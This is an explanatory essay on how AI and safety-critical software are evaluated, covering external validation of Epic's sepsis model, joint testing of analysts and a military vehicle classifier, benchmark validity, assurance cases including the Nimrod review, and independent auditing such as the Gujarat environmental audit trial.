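In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, University of Michigan researchers Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on their own hospital's records. Across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019, its AUC was only 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, even though it raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. When it raised an alert, the patient had sepsis only 12% of the time.

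Much of the gap came from how each side defined success. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore get credit for predicting what a doctor had already noticed. In effect, it had passed a form of verification but failed validation. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, considered Epic's definition clinically unhelpful, though he did not think the company's analysis was wrong by that definition.

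In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, a later study at the same hospital, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered by calculating the AUC in three ways for 77,582 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also removed scores from after staff had begun to test for sepsis or treat it, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model had less data at that stage, but a warning would also be most useful then.

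Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold and had not tuned the model to their hospital, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had apparently counted the same patients but treated the number as a weakness, since 183 is 7% of the 2,552 cases. Both descriptions are fair, but to find those 183 patients, the model would have issued alerts on about 6,900 hospital stays, or 38 stays for each extra patient found.

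Other hospitals got different results from the same model, some worse. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It had begun work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study can't have been the original reason for the update. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also switched to an international consensus definition of sepsis. Each hospital can now tune the model on data from its own past patients.

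Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It was clearly better than the old version, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The health system with the highest AUC did not have the most reliable alerts, because sepsis was rarer among its patients. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

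Even for the new version, measured performance depends on whether researchers evaluate patients or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 when it evaluated each patient once, using their highest score, and 0.62 when it evaluated every score separately. A buyer who sees only one of these figures could easily misjudge how well the model performs.

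The old model stayed in use after independent testing. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic said more than 100 healthcare organisations still had it.

### Testing people and software together

Software that scores poorly on its own may still help a team. In a randomised trial at a Cleveland hospital in 2019, apparently with the first Epic model, staff saw an early-warning flag for some emergency patients but not others, and the flag also notified a pharmacist. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 285 patients in the flagged group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other 313. The flagged group also had more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (a median of 24.1, compared with 22.5).

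Tarabichi objected that other studies had "assessed how that score worked in isolation", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Early-warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates* (2021). His trial avoids this problem, but it was small and took place at one hospital. Much of the benefit may have come from the pharmacist, so a hospital that bought the same model without involving its pharmacists could not expect the same result.

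The ministry has a similar reason to test its analysts and software together, since the number of wrong marks that pass depends on both. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The test also has to run at a realistic pace, because an analyst who is careful with nine marks a day may not be careful with several hundred. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added large language models, and that people's ability to cross-check is eroding.

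Testing the software and analyst together can require many more cases than testing the software alone. If the ministry requires that no more than 0.1% of civilian vehicles remain marked as military after the analyst's review, the software and analyst together would need to classify 2,995 civilian vehicles without an error to show this with 95% confidence.

The ministry could do less testing by measuring the analyst separately, secretly adding wrong marks to the normal queue. If the analyst catches all of 29 planted errors, the ministry can be 95% confident that the analyst misses fewer than 10% of such errors, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. Combined with software that wrongly marks fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles, this would meet the joint limit, though with less than 95% confidence because either result could be wrong. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as the software's real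 ones. If testers plant obvious family cars but the software's mistakes are blurry pickups, the test will overstate how many errors the analyst catches.

### What benchmarks measure

For general-purpose AI models, buyers often start with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. A benchmark is useful only if its score is good evidence of the ability the buyer cares about, a property researchers call construct validity. For example, a benchmark might use school mathematics problems to measure "reasoning", but a model could do well because it had seen similar problems in training.

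In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About a fifth of the benchmarks did not define what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell whether a difference in scores reflects a better model or chance. On a test of 100 questions, two equally good models could easily score five percentage points apart by chance.

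The choice of questions can also make scores misleading. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses convenient numbers. A high score on AIME does not show that a model can do the same mathematics with awkward numbers. Their review covered papers up to 2024, and newer benchmarks may be better. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes checking whether several tests of the same supposed ability produce similar results. If two tests of mathematical reasoning rank models very differently, at least one of them is probably measuring something else.

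A single score can also hide inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries, but 29.4 points behind on consistency.

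When one mistake in 16 tries counts as failure, the consistency score will inevitably be somewhat lower than the single-try score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would have led to a consistency score of about 70%. It scored 92.4% because it tended to fail repeatedly on the same few questions. This pattern raised its consistency score, but it also means that asking the model the same question again would seldom expose a mistake.

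These results are also not a fair estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower share than the best models did, and nobody tested whether people were consistent. The type of error is more relevant to the ministry. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, often by miscounting objects or misjudging positions, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. The ministry's specialised software may behave differently, but the ministry should still test it separately on partly hidden vehicles.

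The UK's National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, has set up a Centre for AI Measurement to improve methods like these. Between September and 9 October 2026, it asked developers, buyers and regulators what they needed to test but couldn't. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explains that a buyer needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its result and how far the result applies to their setting. Better measurement can establish the conditions and the uncertainty, but judging how far the result applies also requires knowledge of the buyer's data, staff and working methods.

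### What proofs can establish

For some software, engineers can use formal verification instead of testing it on a sample of inputs. They state mathematically what a program must do and prove that the code does it for every input the statement covers. Another program checks each step of the proof. This used to take so much work that engineers reserved it for small, critical programs, such as the seL4 operating system kernel, but AI is now making it practical for much more software. Kelly and colleagues note that models that still fail simple visual questions have also contributed to machine-checked mathematics.

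The ministry could use such proofs for the ordinary code around its vehicle classifier. A proof could establish that the program never sends a mark to a target list without a recorded approval, or that a corrupted video file can't make it overwrite its own memory. No number of test flights could rule out every such failure. But a proof depends on assumptions, including that the hardware works and that the mathematical statement expresses what the ministry wants. It also couldn't establish whether the person who pressed "approve" had looked at the truck.

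Engineers can also prove some narrow facts about learned behaviour, for example that brightening a particular image by up to 2% will not change the software's answer. They cannot prove in this way that the software marks fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles as military, because nobody can define "civilian vehicle" in terms of pixels, which is why the task needs machine learning. Evidence for the 1% limit has to come from tests on real vehicles, so any argument that the software is fit for use has to include the conditions of those tests.

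## Assurance cases

Suppose testers show the ministry's software 628 civilian vehicles and it wrongly marks two of them as military. The official who must approve the software still needs to know why those vehicles resemble the ones the drones will film, why an error rate of 1% is low enough, and how many mistakes the ministry relies on its analysts to catch. An assurance case records these answers. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions, and it includes the argument's assumptions.

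Most assurance cases so far have been about safety, and engineers call these safety cases. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) extends the method to ethical aims.

### Origins and parts

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry in the 1950s. It spread as British safety law changed. According to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, regulators used to respond to accidents by prescribing specific precautions, and could not keep up with new technology. A 1974 law set goals instead and let organisations decide how to meet them. After an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry led to 1992 regulations requiring safety cases offshore. Under this approach, the operator has to show that its system is safe, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it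 is dangerous.

An assurance case has four main parts. The claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. The evidence is what people have observed, measured or calculated. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the context specifies the use and conditions that the claim covers. Tim Kelly, who developed much of the method at the University of York in the 1990s, thought that engineers often neglected the argument. They collected test reports and left readers to work out what the reports proved.

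Researchers at York also developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way to draw the case as a diagram. The main claim is at the top and branches into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation, which has six main elements.

| Element | What it contains | In the ministry's case |
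|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The software wrongly marks fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles as military |
| Strategy | The way smaller claims add up to a larger one | Multiply the software's error rate by the share of errors that analysts miss |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The report of the test on 628 vehicles |
| Context | Information that limits the claim | The camera, flying height, terrain and light |
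| Assumption | A statement that the engineers rely on without proving it here | Commanders get a second source before they order a strike |
| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why the ministry set the limit at 1% |

Engineers can also put a diamond under any part they haven't yet developed, so that readers can see the gap.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Engineers can't trace a safety requirement to particular rules inside a trained model, so they need other reasons to trust the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) offers a method for assembling those reasons while developers build the model. AMLAS has six stages, each of which produces both evidence and a section of the assurance argument.

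Engineers first decide how much of the whole system's safety depends on the machine-learning component. They have to account for what people contribute and for the risk of automation bias. If the ministry relies on its analysts to catch 90% of wrong marks, it should say so at this step, because the software's 1% limit depends on that rate.

In the second stage, they turn the safety requirements into measurable properties of the model's output. For instance, a self-driving car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. One requirement is therefore that the box the software draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain them. Other requirements cover changes in lighting and posture. Expert judgement or simulation is then used to check whether a system that met all these requirements would be safe.

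The third stage covers data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and few datasets will include them all, so the engineers have to find the gaps and argue that they don't matter. Accuracy depends on the labels. In one study of retinal scans, the same model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled the correct labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

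The engineers also set aside verification data. A separate team collects this data to find realistic ways of making the model fail, and keeps it hidden from the developers.

In the fourth stage, developers train several candidate models, compare them on internal test data and record why they chose one. In the fifth, they test the chosen model on the hidden verification data. In the sixth, engineers install it in the full system and test it again, because some requirements, such as a limit on processing time, only make sense there. If the results at any stage are bad, the engineers may have to return to an earlier one.

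*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to the component that detects pedestrians in an emergency braking system, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that a full AMLAS process produces. That is a lot of work for one component, yet AMLAS still takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, and records this as an assumption. If the ministry had set the wrong limit, its engineers could follow all six stages properly and still produce software that nobody should use. The method is also designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it suits a vehicle classifier better than a chatbot.

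### A case for the ministry's software

The ministry's top claim is that the software is acceptable for use in summer daylight to mark vehicles for an analyst. The ministry could support this claim with six sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It is acceptable for up to 10 in every 10,000 civilian vehicles to remain marked as military after review | A risk assessment, a comparison with analysts working without the software, and the signature of the official who accepts the residual risk |
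| The software wrongly marks fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles | A test on 628 civilian vehicles with no more than two errors, using footage the supplier has never seen |
| The labels in the test footage are correct | Records of each vehicle's true type from people who inspected it on the ground |
| Analysts miss fewer than 10% of wrong marks | A trial at normal working pace in which they caught all 29 planted errors |
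| Nobody treats an unmarked vehicle as confirmed civilian | Written orders, and observation of soldiers during an exercise |
| The ministry uses only the tested version, and only in summer daylight | A technical lock and a log of every flight |

The argument that connects these is mostly arithmetic. Multiplying the software's error rate by the share of errors that analysts miss gives fewer than 10 wrong marks per 10,000 civilian vehicles. But the six sub-claims are enough only if the software can't cause serious harm in some other way, for example because an enemy tampers with the video link. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends writing a condition like this as a separate claim with its own evidence. Here, the evidence could be a list of hazards that pilots, analysts and security staff have all reviewed.

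Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "defeater" for an objection that would overturn the argument. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not support the claim, even though the claim may be true. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

Mistakes in the inspectors' labels could undermine the ministry's case. Suppose the inspectors labelled every pickup near the front line as military. The test would then miss any farmers' pickups there that the software wrongly marked as military. If 1,000 of the 10,000 civilian vehicles in a month are such pickups, and the software marks half of them as military, that makes 500 wrong marks, when the limit allows 100 in total. The testers counted their two errors correctly, but that count would no longer support the 1% claim.

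Evidence from dusty conditions could rebut the claim. Suppose a trial flight on a dry afternoon, well within "summer daylight", shows that in dust the software wrongly marks 4% of civilian vehicles and analysts miss half of these errors. Analysts would then miss 200 wrong marks for every 10,000 civilian vehicles, 20 times the limit. The increase is large because dust affects both the software and the analysts. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, warn that a tree-shaped argument hides this kind of problem because it does not show how a single factor can weaken several branches.

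The ministry can respond to the first objection by inspecting the vehicles again and repeating the test with farm pickups included. It could respond to the second by narrowing the top claim to exclude dusty conditions. This would be honest but would make the software less useful, and the official should ask whether a commander would switch it off during an operation when dust starts to blow.

### The Nimrod safety case

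On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The UK Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod that was supposed to identify this kind of danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated what had gone wrong.

He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, entered a compartment in the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. The Military Aviation Authority notes that quite possibly no part of the aircraft had failed, since the overflow valve and the duct both worked as designed. Testing the parts separately would not have revealed the danger. That required an argument about the whole aircraft, but the safety case, which was meant to provide one, relied on several false premises.

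| What the safety case assumed | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and a leak a fortnight by 2006 |

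If the left-hand column had been true, it would have been reasonable to conclude that the risk of fire was low. Many of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected the column. But Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that none of them had helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed.

Those who prepared the case also treated unanswered questions as settled. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. According to the summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company gave its customer the impression the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence's project team later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable" on what Haddon-Cave considered a plainly inadequate basis. QinetiQ,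 the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

The underlying reasoning was circular. The people involved assumed the conclusion, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, which left some 15 years of relevant experience. Even with a 2% chance of a fatal fire every year, the fleet would have had a 74% chance of getting through 15 years without one (0.98^15).

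Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and thought the wider system had put "paper safety" ahead of real safety, but he wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep the method. He proposed calling the documents "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. He also proposed that they be short and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He distrusted elaborate GSN diagrams, some of them yards long, because readers can be reassured by their complexity without following the argument.

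### The confirmation-bias debate

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the method itself. She argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that a case can always be made for a system's safety, whether or not the system is safe. Because of confirmation bias, people whose task is to prove it safe will look for evidence that it is and read ambiguous evidence as support. She concludes that regulators should not certify safety on the basis of such arguments. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, agrees about the bias, citing research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without it.

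The Nimrod case fits this description well, but Leveson overstates the investigation's findings when she writes that it placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave blamed a badly made safety case, along with design flaws, years of budget cuts and constant reorganisation.

Leveson's alternatives are prescribed procedures and analyses that look for danger. In *NYTimes*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that confirmation bias does not arise when engineers have to follow a specific process, because they don't choose what to show the regulator. This seems too optimistic, since they still have to judge how serious each hazard is, and the Nimrod project team didn't follow its own safety management plan. Her case for looking directly for danger is stronger. She reports that her method of hazard analysis found so many ways a US missile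 defence system could launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. Many of these accidental launches could happen with every component working as intended.

Some practitioners don't recognise the bias she describes. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on the same mailing list, one engineer saw no systematic difference between assessments based on safety cases and those in civil aerospace, and knew of companies that submitted the same material for both. Another contributor set out to argue that an emergency door release made a passenger train safer, but found that it increased the risk. These are anecdotes, but the second shows that the bias isn't inevitable.

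The dispute is partly about definitions. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which summarises her criticisms, replies that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe.

Assurance 2.0 is the most developed attempt to build this into the method. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards, and to record each one with its answer. One way is to write a counter-case, which argues that the top claim is false. They also want each step to be deductive as far as possible, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. A team that can't yet manage this should insert a claim that something is missing, with no evidence under it, as a reminder.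 Some doubts will always remain, but the team must know about them and have consciously accepted them.

They also have a stricter test for evidence. It isn't enough that the evidence is likely if the claim is true. It must be much less likely if the claim is false. One measure they discuss, for evidence e and claim c, is:

(P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c))

This value is close to 1 for strong evidence, around zero for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. If we assume that the chance of the Nimrod going 15 years without a fatal fire was 1 if it was safe and 0.74 if it faced the 2% annual risk, the result is 0.26 / 1.74, or about 0.15. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements of high, medium or low to calculated values, but even a rough judgement would have shown that the record proved little. A search for contrary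 evidence would also have found that another Nimrod's hot-air duct ruptured in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress.

None of this removes the bias completely, because the team that wants approval still decides which doubts are credible. An outsider can challenge those decisions, but only with enough skill and time. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but this made no difference. The Military Aviation Authority repeats Kelly's warning that organisations train people to write safety cases but forget to train anyone to criticise them.

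### Evidence that assurance cases help

Nobody has shown that assurance cases lead to better decisions. Even Habli and colleagues at York, where much of the method comes from, describe the evidence for its value as poor. They call accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully "little more than detailed anecdotes". Leveson, on the other side of the debate, says much the same. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work.

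A proper experiment on assurance cases would be very expensive, because researchers would need two teams to develop the same complex system, one with an assurance case and one without, and then wait for accidents that should be rare in both. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety methods also lack experimental evidence. They think the useful question is whether assurance cases do more good than other uses of the same money, and they propose starting with close observation of how engineers write and use them. If the main benefit is that engineers understand their own system better, software that writes the case for them could remove that benefit.

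Assurance cases have been adopted even though this question remains open. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists international standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste that recommend them.

Researchers have also begun to apply the method to the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0 to examine how much confidence a decision-maker should place in the top claim. A single figure for that confidence depends on how far the doubts about the sub-claims overlap. If the ministry were 95% sure of each of its six sub-claims, its confidence that all six were true could be about 74% with independent doubts (0.95^6), 95% with doubts that overlapped completely, and 70% with doubts that never overlapped. Nobody knows how far the doubts overlap,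 and the 95% figures are themselves judgements, so Bloomfield and Rushby advise using such totals only to compare one version of a case with another.

Assurance cases are also harder to make for general-purpose models, because Kelly held that nobody can argue that a system is safe without saying what it is for, and people use these models for almost anything. A developer can instead make a narrower claim, such as that a particular model can't give a novice much help with a cyberattack. The evidence might be a series of tests in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it. One obvious defeater is that the testers didn't draw out the model's full capabilities, and that more determined users will. Another is that the developer later connects the model to new tools, so the old tests no longer apply to the current product.

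## Independent audit and certification

A developer that writes the assurance case for its own product also chooses which doubts to mention. An audit, which someone other than the developer can carry out, is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, such as the ministry's 1% limit on wrongly marked civilian vehicles.

### Who does the audit

An organisation's own staff can audit it (a first-party audit), its customer can (second-party), or an independent body can (third-party). For the ministry's software, the three kinds of auditor would differ in what they can see, what they know and what they stand to gain.

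| | Supplier's staff (first-party) | Ministry (second-party) | Outside firm (third-party) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, training data, records of past failures and the developers themselves | Whatever the contract guarantees | Whatever the supplier agrees to show or a law makes it show |
| Expertise | Know the software well, but not the conditions of use | Know the terrain and the analysts, but may lack machine learning specialists | May have audited many similar products, but may never have worked with drone footage |
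| Conflict of interest | Their employer wants the sale | The ministry suffers if the software fails, but the officials who chose it may want it to look good | The supplier is often the paying client and can hire another firm next time |

The people with the best access to an AI system usually have the strongest reason to approve it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off at the companies that build the most capable models. The companies' own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility. Outsiders are more credible, but they mostly see only public information and products. Developers that give outsiders more access usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

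Being a customer or an outsider is no guarantee of a careful audit, either, as the Nimrod safety case showed.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, sets out the best-known method for first-party AI audits. Auditors inside the company define the audit's scope, map who built the system and whom it affects, collect documents about the data and the model, test the system, and then weigh the results against the company's principles. They aim to do this before release, when the company can still change or cancel the product. The paper illustrates the method with invented products, so it does not show how many real failures the method would catch. Under this method, the auditors still work for the company whose launch they might delay.

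### Auditing a product and auditing an organisation

A product audit examines one system, such as a particular version of the vehicle software. An organisational audit examines how the supplier makes decisions, keeps records and handles complaints. Either can lead to certification, a third party's formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system. The certification body's auditors read policies, interview staff and examine a sample of records. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

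The ministry could learn very little from this about the software it wants to buy. Suppose the supplier makes 40 AI systems and the auditors look at the records for five. If they picked the five at random, the chance that they looked at the vehicle software's records is one in eight. Even if they did, the standard sets no limit on errors, so a supplier that tolerates wrong marks on 5% of civilian vehicles could get the same certificate as one that tolerates 0.5%.

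A product audit has the opposite weakness. It could establish that this version of the software meets the 1% limit in summer daylight, but not whether the next version will, or whether the supplier would report a fault to the ministry. A certified management system is at least some evidence of both. Brundage and colleagues add that some dangers never show up in product tests. A thief could steal a model because the company's security is poor, or a model could cause harm inside the company before any customer has used it.

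Some auditors now combine examinations of a company's internal controls with technical tests of its AI agents. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the professional body for American accountants and a company called AIUC have announced a joint service in which auditors use an established controls examination and repeat the technical tests every quarter.

### The Gujarat trial

The best causal evidence on auditors' independence comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting industrial plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit each plant in three seasons, measure its pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification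 for inaccurate reports.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost an estimated 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

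- **Choice.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Pay.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- **Checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Rewards.** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

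Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, where the auditors had not expected their readings to be checked. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking implausibly low. The engineers found only 19% in that band.

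Across all the pollutants, the trial's estimates give the following picture.

| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Largest possible share of favourable readings that were true | 66% | 92% |

The last row is calculated from the first two. Under the old rules, at most 56 of every 85 favourable readings (66%) could have been true. A regulator who knew nothing about a plant would have expected 56% of its readings to be within the limit, so a favourable audit added little, whereas under the new rules it was fairly good evidence.

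False reports fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The drop therefore seems to come from better incentives rather than better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, but the average plant without further treatment of its wastewater was at 191, so it could cut pollution by that much and still be far over the limit. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The biggest reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A few extremely dirty plants under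 the old rules also inflated the estimate, which dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped extreme readings.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not assign them at random. The changes probably also depend on one another. A flat fee would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, as would randomly assigning auditors if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

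### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, since a developer that hires its own auditor can also replace it, but the remedy is harder to transfer.

Repeat readings worked because two teams could measure the same chimney in the same way. The ministry could similarly have a second team rerun the test on 628 civilian vehicles. If an auditor invented the results for ten such systems, and each had a 20% chance of a conclusive repeat test, the chance of exposing at least one invented result would be 89% (1 − 0.8^10). But two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a developer's safeguards against misuse are adequate, so a different answer from the second would not show that the first had lied.

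Random assignment requires many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, all doing a standard job. Far fewer organisations could examine a frontier model, and some specialise in one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks.

The regulator in the trial was also willing to punish plants. In the year before the trial began, about 10% of them had their utilities cut off at least once. If the plants had expected the regulator to ignore the audit reports, more truthful reports would probably not have reduced pollution.

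### Research on AI audits

Publishing an audit can put pressure on a company even when no regulator is involved. In 2018, the *Gender Shades* audit tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed people's sex from photographs. The software was much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months, with error rates for darker-skinned women between 18 and 30 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

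This was not a randomised trial, and the three companies could have tuned their software to the audit's photographs. It is still good evidence that outsiders can get a product changed with only a customer's access. But the task was unusually easy to audit, because the auditors already knew the right answer for every photograph and could publish the errors without anyone's permission.

Other failures are much harder to find from outside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors will miss problems if they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Auditors with access to the model's internal numbers can search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, or retrain it to see what abilities its safeguards conceal. Documents about its training and the company's own tests also help them decide where to look. The technical argument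 is persuasive, but the paper doesn't measure how many more problems auditors would find in practice with this access.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to have this kind of access, and also to see governance records and interview staff. A developer could protect its secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

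They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", so that readers can tell how much the auditors took on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

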